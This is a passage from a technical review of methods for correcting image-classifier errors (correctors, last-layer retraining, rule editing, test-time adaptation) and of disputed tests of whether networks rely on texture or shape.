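A corrector can also reject an answer without replacing it. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, proved bounds for this that need no assumption about the shape or dimension of the data. For each class, their corrector boils the network's features down to one number and rejects the answer if the number is below a threshold. The designer sets the threshold so that a share Δ of the m known errors falls below it. The chance of rejecting a new error is then at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and Δ, of

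(Δ − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2mε²)).

The ε is there because the known errors are only a sample. If the threshold catches 90% of 100 known errors, the formula guarantees that it will catch at least 73% of new ones. With 1,000 known errors, the guarantee rises to 84%. The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the known ones, and if the designer chooses the calculation that produces the number without using the data that set the threshold.

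Tyukin and colleagues applied this to photographs of broken Roman pottery in five forms. The network alone was right on about 42% of 887 test images. With the corrector, the system answered for 157 images and was right on 108 of them, or 69%. It withheld the other 730 answers, about 260 of which would have been correct. That may suit an archaeologist who can examine the remaining images by hand, but it would be of little use in an automatic system.

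The guarantee held on the test images for three of the five forms. For the other two, 58% and 73% of the errors got through, above the bounds of 39% and 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers of test errors, 12 and 15. Another possible reason is that they had too few labelled images to meet the theorem's conditions, and used the same data to choose the calculation and to set the threshold.

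A longer paper from the same group, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (2024), adds bounds that still apply when some classes become more or less common, and uses correctors to moderate the answers of large language models. However, a change in how common elephants are is a much milder problem than a change in what they look like, as happens in restyled pictures. A corrector would need new examples to deal with such pictures.

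### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repair the network itself but leave nearly all of it alone. ResNet-50's last layer computes the score of class c as

s_c = Σ_k w_ck z_k + b_c,

where z_k is one of the 2,048 features from the earlier layers, w_ck is its weight for that class and b_c is a constant. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the features, discard the old weights and fit new ones on a small set of images in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label.

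Kirichenko and colleagues' main example is a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. Suppose a picture shows a duck on a lawn, and features of the bird add 2 to the score for "waterbird" while features of the lawn subtract 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the bird as a landbird. If retraining halves the weights on the background features, the total becomes 0.5 and the network classifies the bird correctly. This calculation is simplified, but the researchers found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

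The usual measure is accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately. Retraining the last layer on about 500 images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Training all the layers from scratch on the same images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%.

The method works because the network had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with a network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group in ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%.

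They found something similar in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After they fitted its last layer to ordinary pictures in nine broad classes, the network correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Refitting the layer on random backgrounds substantially improved accuracy on both sets and on objects placed in front of paintings. It made little difference on the artistic renditions, where the background is not the main difficulty.

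To reduce the network's reliance on texture, they refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, the restyled pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to train whole networks. The table compares refitting the last layer with training the whole network, and its last three columns give accuracy.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
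| Ordinary photographs only | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer refitted on restyled pictures | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer refitted on both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on restyled pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network trained on both kinds | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

When the training included both kinds of picture, refitting the last layer produced most of the increase in shape bias that training the whole network did, and nearly all of the improvement on renditions. Some of the reliance on texture must come from how the last layer weighs its features. But on corrupted images, refitting gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for full training. Resistance to noise and blur seems to depend more on the features themselves, which refitting leaves unchanged.

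A practical drawback of both last-layer retraining and correctors is that someone must know what is going wrong. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) emphasises that last-layer retraining needs a balanced set of images free of the misleading cue. One can make such a set by cutting and pasting when the cue is the background, but there is no obvious way to make one for a cue that nobody has noticed. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues reduced the need for labels by holding back some training images and giving more weight to those on which the network did badly.

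Later work has mostly refined the method. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures to 97% and found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from training methods designed to avoid misleading cues. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines how heavily to weight different examples when refitting the layer, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines the method's surprising success. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) applies the rescaling step from Fisher's discriminant to linear classifiers fitted on a network's features.

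### Rewriting a rule inside the network

Sometimes the owner knows which pattern misleads the network. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to change the network's response to that pattern using only one example. The method adapts an earlier one for editing networks that generate pictures.

Suppose a network recognises cars by their wheels and fails when the wheels are wooden. The editor copies a photograph of a car and replaces the wheels in the copy with wooden ones. At a chosen layer, the wooden wheel produces an input vector k*, called the key, and the normal wheel in the original photograph produces an output vector v*, called the value. The edit changes the layer's weights W so that the wooden wheel's key produces the normal wheel's value. Later layers then receive the signal for an ordinary wheel, whether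 the vehicle is a car, a truck or a scooter.

The change has a restricted form, so that it disturbs other patterns as little as possible:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

Here d is the main direction of the keys for the wooden wheel, C describes how the keys for other patterns vary, and Λ is the vector the method solves for. In a simple linear layer, the edit changes the output for an input k by Λ times the number (C⁻¹d)ᵀk. If that number is zero, the output stays the same. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in directions that are common among the keys for other patterns.

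In one test, Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG-16 to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads, using one photograph of a police van with snow pasted over the road. The edited network made fewer errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Simply training the network further on the same picture did not help. On 246 ImageNet test photographs containing snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications.

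They also edited CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written labels. CLIP called many household objects iPods if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. Teaching the network to treat the word as a blank area, again from one example, removed all of these errors. Further training also fixed many of them, but it damaged the network's behaviour on other pictures.

A larger test used style transfer to change one element at a time in existing photographs, for instance by giving wheels a wooden texture. Editing the network with three examples from a single class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues allowed only edits that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. Further training corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it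 fixed.

These edits repair texture reliance only in a limited sense, since the network learns to accept an unfamiliar surface in place of a familiar one but does not learn to use shape more. This becomes a problem when the unfamiliar surface belongs to another class. An edit that made the network treat elephant skin as cat fur would help it recognise a cat with elephant skin, but would also make real elephants harder to recognise. Santurkar and colleagues warn of this problem with snow, which may be essential for recognising some classes, and they manually excluded such cases from the larger test.

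### Adapting to images during use

Correctors, refitted layers and edits all need labelled or specially made examples, but a network can also adapt to new conditions using only the unlabelled images it receives in use. One common method updates batch normalisation, a step in networks such as ResNet-50 that subtracts the mean from each map of responses and divides the result by the standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training images, but this method recalculates them from the new images.

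Suppose a map had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog lowers these to 6 and 2. An edge that used to produce a response of 14, one standard deviation above the mean, now produces 8. With the training figures, the network converts 8 to (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, as if the edge were weaker than average. With the fog figures, it gets (8 − 6)/2 = 1, the same as before the fog.

Adapting a network to new averages requires a fair number of images from the new conditions, as Santurkar and colleagues note of adaptation methods generally. It also works best when the disturbance affects most images in a similar way. If a camera points at a field of sheep all day, the new averages will reflect the sheep as well as the weather, and adapting to them could remove useful evidence.

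There is little reason to expect such adaptation to reduce texture reliance. It shifts and rescales each map as a whole, which can restore responses that fog has weakened. But in an image of a cat with elephant skin, the responses to the skin are strong and accurate, and recalculating an average does not make the network ignore them. Methods that also change the network's weights during use could do more, but they have no labels to show directly that the correct answer is "cat".

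### When the network never learned the feature

A corrector could handle the cat with elephant skin if its training included enough similar errors. Its detector would use features that distinguish these pictures from real elephants, such as the outline of a pointed ear. If the network's features are the same for both, no detector that relies on them can tell the pictures apart, however many dimensions the features have. The corrector could still pass doubtful pictures to a person or to another network trained on silhouettes, but that person or network would then be the one recognising the shape.

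Last-layer retraining faces the same limit, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. In training, the top digit always matched the label, and the network learned to rely on it completely. When the two halves disagreed, its worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then fitted a new last layer to see whether the features contained any information about the bottom half. The new layer did well when the bottom half showed a second digit or a piece of clothing, but it could not reliably recover the answer from photographs of cars and trucks, the most difficult case. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three cases.

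A few exceptions in the training data can be enough for a network to learn a second cue, even if it hardly uses that cue. Training on general images first also helps. For the bird pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet. When they trained on the small bird collection alone, refitting the last layer brought worst-group accuracy to only 53.9%, because the network had learned poor features.

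Refitting the last layer raised the shape bias of ImageNet networks, so their earlier layers evidently already had some shape features. But with restyled pictures alone, shape bias was 34.0% after refitting and 81.4% after training the whole network. Much of the increase to 81.4% must therefore come from changes in the earlier layers. Those changes may not all be new shape features, because the fully retrained network could also have stopped representing texture.

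## Whether the standard tests measure reliance on texture

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gives fewer texture answers, even if it gives no more shape answers. The cue-conflict test only measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and in ordinary photographs they agree. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant might still recognise most real cats by their ears.

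Much of the argument for new designs relies on this score. Several groups have built other tests since 2023, and some conclusions change depending on the test.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object that the "textures" in the original images also contain colour and pieces of outline. Like Kayyam, they object to the background texture, which favours texture answers from any network that adds up evidence over the whole picture. The icons that people clicked on showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

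*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* directly supports the objection about backgrounds. Fenil Doshi and colleagues erased the texture outside the object's outline and retested 86 networks. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on restyled pictures raises it, although the networks and the outlines had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is missing. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid of tiles about 75 pixels wide and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a six-by-six grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby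 pixels of similar colour. They converted the pictures to grey-scale to remove colour.

Twenty people did the same task. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names, or pressed a "not clear" button if they couldn't recognise it. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so only four people judged each version. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

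| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
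| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict result may have reflected this reliance. People's accuracy also fell most when local shape was disrupted, but it fell far less than the network's. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to matching people.

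### Whether the alterations are comparable

Comparing 80% with 28% is fair only if the two alterations do similar amounts of damage, but Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that they don't. Two measures of fine detail averaged 52% of their original value after bilateral filtering, while two measures of edge structure averaged 18% after small-tile shuffling. The filter therefore left about half of the texture in place, which could be enough for a network that depends heavily on texture.

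Shuffling the tiles also adds straight seams that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams onto unshuffled pictures. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with full shuffling. The seams could account for about half of ResNet-50's loss, though they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams alone and 35% with shuffling. The seams evidently affect some networks more than others, so some of the differences in the local-shape column may have little to do with shape.

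The choice of photographs may have made the networks look less dependent on any single cue. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these probably contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the loss from smoothing texture was nearly twice as large as before, perhaps partly because many of these classes are dog breeds that differ in their coats.

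*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. The researchers describe every picture by hand-designed measurements of its coarse and fine patterns, then find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They compute how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each:

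J = S_B / S_W.

Here S_B is the scatter of the category averages around the overall average, and S_W is the scatter of individual pictures around their own category's average. The damage done by an alteration is then

1 − J_altered / J_clean.

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The study compared Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whether or not they are similar, with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested did worse on blurred pictures than on bent ones. From this, the researchers conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

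The calibration addresses a real weakness in the earlier comparison, but it may not be what reversed the result. In a pilot at fixed settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64.1%) than under bending (72.3%). The researchers had also changed both alterations, and each change favours their conclusion. Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, and bending leaves an animal's ear attached to its head, where small-tile shuffling would often cut through it. They limit their conclusion to these alterations, networks, pictures and measurements. On present evidence, the answer to whether ResNet-50 relies more on texture or on local shape varies with how each is removed.

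### Measuring each cue separately

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out to replace the ratio used to measure shape bias. That ratio gives the same score to a network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% as to one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

They also measured how hard the original images are to read. When asked to name both cues, people named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. The usual scoring hides a similar difficulty in networks because it ignores all classes outside the test's categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the scoring can record "cat". When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 classes, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%.

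The researchers' own images each show only one cue, either shape or texture. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearrange them. The images come from 6,000 photographs. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

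The score also gives partial credit for near misses. If r_i is the position of the right label in the network's ranking of all classes for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i.

Suppose a network ranks the right label first, second and tenth on three images. Its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Each network has one sensitivity for shape and another for texture, and its texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

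By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 has almost no preference. Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 on their images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The separate scores for four versions of ResNet-50 show how much information the ratio can leave out.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
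| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Restyled and ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| A modern recipe | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial, with the largest perturbations of one type | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but is the worst of the four at recognising shapes. Across 12 such networks, adversarial training had no statistically significant effect on preference in the new test (p = 0.489), while the cue-conflict test showed a strong shift towards shape. Compared with standard training, the modern recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes but slightly lowered its shape bias.

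Kim and colleagues present such results as proof that their test works, since it finds a greater preference for shape after training designed to promote shape but not after adversarial training. This argument assumes that the first kind of training increases the use of shape, which is part of what the test is supposed to determine. The separate sensitivities are more persuasive because they do not depend on this assumption.

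The preference of 0.49 is also less informative than it looks. Shape scores come from hourglasses and clocks, and texture scores from strawberries and cheetahs, so the balance depends on how hard each set is. In categories without a distinctive shape or texture, training on restyled pictures had no detectable effect on preference (p = 0.919), but adversarial training did. A contour drawing also contains the details of an object's parts as well as its outline, so a network could score well on shape by recognising one part.

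### Two animals from the same pieces

The anagram test isolates the arrangement of parts. The researchers made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles, which show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They used an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step to match a written description. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for the first animal and once for the second with the tiles rearranged. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first, so that each tile came to fit both animals.

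There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network earns credit for a pair only if it names both animals:

configural shape score = (1/N) Σ_i [both pictures in pair i named correctly],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that used the contents of the tiles and ignored their order would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. Suppressing texture can't raise the score by itself.

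| Network | Learned from | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled photographs | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled pictures | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 56 | 77.8% |

The BagNet result rules out the possibility that networks recognise the animal just from the new local patterns that form along the seams between tiles. BagNet can use these patterns but cannot relate distant parts of the image, and its three versions got only one, two and four pairs right.

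Training on restyled pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations all raise shape bias, but they barely moved the configural score. Across all 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A designer who selected networks for shape bias could easily pick one that is insensitive to how parts fit together.

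To find out how the best networks use arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention inside DINOv2, a transformer that divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. At a chosen depth, they let each patch draw information only from patches within one or two steps of it, or only from patches farther away. The class token could still draw on everything. The configural score dropped sharply when only nearby patches were available, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers, but hardly changed when only distant patches were available. The same restriction had less effect on the ViT trained on labelled photographs, which already scored poorly without it.

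A second experiment covered networks without attention. The researchers compared a network's internal response to a wolf with its responses to an elephant made of the same tiles and to another wolf made of different tiles. In ResNet-50, the responses to the wolf and elephant that shared tiles remained more similar up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on pictures and text, that pair was more similar in the early layers, but the two wolves were more similar by the later layers. A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that high-scoring networks retain each patch's position into their deeper layers while they combine its content with information from far away.

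Part of ResNet-50's low score may reflect unfamiliarity with paintings. All the test's pictures are generated paintings with a black paint texture on grey. ImageNet's collectors left paintings out, while the web pictures used to train other networks probably include many. A network that can't recognise a painted wolf fails the pair regardless of how it handles arrangement. The comparison of internal responses makes this unlikely to explain the whole gap. ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 by only five pairs, which could easily be chance.

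A test with photographs supports the main result. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet pictures, keeping the local patterns but losing the overall layout. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three. A network's choice was the picture whose final-layer features differed most from those of the other two. People were right 85.5% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures was right only 52.6% of the time, though it had the highest shape bias of all the networks compared.

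Wen and colleagues measure whether a network's features represent the layout, not whether the network uses it to choose a label. A transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures scored 93.7%, better than people, perhaps because that task requires it to represent where things are. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) also tests what networks represent. It shows that the internal activity of several recent transformers distinguishes objects from their backgrounds even when the textures are random. These networks therefore contain information about shape, but they may not rely on it to name the object.

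### What each test counts as shape

Much of the disagreement comes from how the tests classify a feature such as an eye or a beak.

| Test | What counts as shape | What counts as texture | An eye or a beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The layout that style transfer preserves | The surface statistics that it transfers, with some colour and outline | Can end up on either side |
| Removing one cue | Contours and the arrangement of parts | Fine detail that a filter smooths away | Mostly shape |
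| Separate cues | Contours on a black background | Rearranged patches from the object's interior | Shape, if it appears in the contours |
| Anagrams | The arrangement of 16 tiles | Not measured separately | Part of a tile's content, so not shape |

These definitions explain why training on restyled pictures raises shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73 in Kim and colleagues' test but hardly affects the anagram score. Surfaces in restyled pictures are misleading, so the network has to use other cues, and the contour of a single part is enough. When Wen and colleagues traced which pixels most influenced such a network's response to a picture of an owl, those in the eye stood out.

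Someone who holds that convolutional networks rely on texture can therefore accept Burgert and colleagues' numbers and reject their conclusion, because dependence on local shape is still dependence on local detail. Kayyam takes this view and does not count a response to fragments of an outline as seeing shape. The tile-shuffling results are what one would expect from a network that ignores arrangement altogether, such as one that averages evidence from windows 33 pixels wide, as BagNet does. By a simple count, about 43% of those windows lie wholly within one tile and survive intact when the tiles are large, but fewer than 3% do when the tiles are small. Such a network would cope with the large-tile shuffle and collapse under the small-tile one, as ResNet-50 did.

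The reply succeeds, but it changes the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so an eye is not a texture. If the problem is local detail in general, removing misleading surfaces from the training pictures will not solve it, because the network can still use eyes and beaks. The anagram results support this. People can also recognise objects from their parts. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the large tiles were shuffled, so they didn't need the whole arrangement to name most of these objects either. They differed most from the standard ResNet-50 when the parts themselves were cut up.

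### Which remedies hold up under another test

Training on restyled pictures makes a network better at recognising contours, and this finding still holds with Kim and colleagues' changed images and scoring. But the anagram test and Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test both count against the claim that it teaches global shape. The gain in shape bias from adversarial training disappears when each cue is scored separately, and adversarial training does not improve performance on anagrams. These tests do not measure its protection against adversarial perturbations.

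Keeping only the strongest activations also leaves the configural score unchanged. The earlier improvement in accuracy on photographs with replaced textures is still evidence that the network resists misleading surfaces, but no longer evidence that it has begun to assemble parts into wholes.

Transformers mostly lose the advantage they showed on cue-conflict images when they learn from labelled photographs alone. ViT-B/16 scored slightly below ResNet-50 in Wen and colleagues' test. In Burgert and colleagues' data, ViT kept 63.6% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept 61.8%. Attention clearly helps DINOv2 relate distant parts, but it was not enough to make the ViT do so.

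The evidence that several other remedies increase shape use comes mainly from the disputed score. These remedies include the retina and V1 stages, very large filters, and refitting the last layer on restyled pictures. An anagram test would show whether any of these networks had become more sensitive to arrangement.

One newer method has passed more than one kind of test. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a way to train a classifier to imitate a network that works from edges. The classifier's answers on cue-conflict images moved close to people's. When the researchers cut pictures into ever finer grids and shuffled the tiles, the classifier's accuracy fell more steeply than the ordinary network's, as expected if it depends more on intact shape. The researchers claim only that its preference shifted towards shape, not that it relies less on texture.

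## Whether training or design decides which cues a network uses

Kayyam argues that convolution pushes networks towards texture however much data they learn from. But networks with the same design can differ greatly in the cues they use when they are trained differently. This was true of two ResNet-50s with different training recipes in Burgert and colleagues' test of local shape, and of two ViT-B/16s in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

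These results suggest that networks rely on texture mainly because of how they are trained. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, and in ImageNet photographs small patches usually predict it well enough. In most experiments so far, reliance on texture has faded when the training changed and persisted when the design changed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if convolution were the cause.

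### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test varies the training with the design fixed, then the design with the training fixed. Suppose a new training method raises a convolutional network's shape bias from 20% to 60% and a transformer's from 25% to 65%. The new training then adds 40 points, and switching to the transformer adds five. If the transformer instead reached 90% with the new training, the effect of each factor would depend on the other, so no single number could describe either effect.

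The result also depends on which designs and training recipes the researchers compare, because either factor looks unimportant when the versions tested are similar.

Burgert and colleagues ran one half of such a test by training ResNet-50 with the same basic recipe on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape, those for medical images leaned more on colour, and those for aerial images relied on texture more than the others did. The texture result makes sense, because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. The same design therefore came to use different cues depending on which ones helped predict the labels.

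### Augmentation, objective and architecture

The most systematic comparison is in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn, using Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, such as an H made of S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both tasks use the same 26 letters, so neither has an advantage other than letter size.

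Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less time to do so. Convolution evidently does not prevent a network from learning how parts are arranged. This is consistent with Kayyam's experiment with striped squares and dotted circles, because Hermann and colleagues tested what a network can learn when only one cue predicts the label, and Kayyam tested which cue it uses when both do.

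Hermann and colleagues trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured their shape bias on cue-conflict images. The standard training procedure crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of its area. A small crop of a cat still contains fur but may lose most of the outline, so cropping makes texture the more dependable cue. When they cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

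They also tested augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
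| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The network named the shape more than three times as often by the end, so the rise in shape bias did not come only from fewer texture answers. Accuracy on sketches, however, rose by seven points with the first three changes and then hardly moved, while shape bias rose another 26 points.

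The training objective, or the task the network learns, had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several tasks that need no class labels, then fitted a final layer to those labels. Shape bias was 32.3% after learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated and 14.4% after learning to match altered copies of a picture, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. SimCLR, which also matches altered copies, reached 37.0%. But ordinary training with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task.

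Changing the design had mixed effects. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%, which is evidence against convolution as the cause of texture bias. However, each attention layer covered only a seven-by-seven neighbourhood, so the network still processed images locally. With the same random cropping, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% and VGG-16 had 11.2%, a 17-point gap that exceeds the gain from any single augmentation in ResNet-50. Training had the larger effect overall because the gains from augmentations add up. Every design that Hermann and colleagues tested still favoured texture under standard training.

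The networks that favoured texture had also learned about shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the activity of ResNet-50's last convolutional block and could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to identify than texture. Shape information then declined in the layers leading to the output, which fits the finding that refitting only the last layer raises shape bias.

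### Making texture useless

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer helps to identify the object. They gave every photograph the surface style of a painting chosen at random from nearly 80,000, so a lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape. Training ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, with no change to its design.

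Style transfer also produced the cue-conflict images, so the network might have learned to cope with restyling in general. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different style-transfer method for the training pictures. The network, trained only on restyled pictures, had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures had 16.4% on restyled ones.

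This is strong evidence that training can make a convolutional network rely less on surface texture, but weaker evidence that training can make it use global shape, since networks trained this way hardly improved on the anagram test.

### Larger datasets and language

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks trained on between one million and about a billion pictures. They tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard convolutional networks trained on very large collections were more accurate than a transformer trained on one million pictures. But when both types were trained on one million pictures, transformers did better than convolutional networks, and they improved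 further with more data.

Accuracy on altered images is only indirect evidence of which cues a network uses, because a large training set may already contain sketches and blurry photographs. The study found a higher shape bias in several of the large-data networks than in standard convolutional networks, but it did not separate the effect of data on this bias from the effect of design.

One study tried to separate the effects of training and design in CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text and made mistakes unusually similar to people's. To test whether better labels were the reason, the researchers used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network handled altered images no better than one trained on the original labels. CLIP's training method was not enough on its own either, since a ResNet-50 trained that way did very poorly. The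 advantage seems to require both the method and a suitable design.

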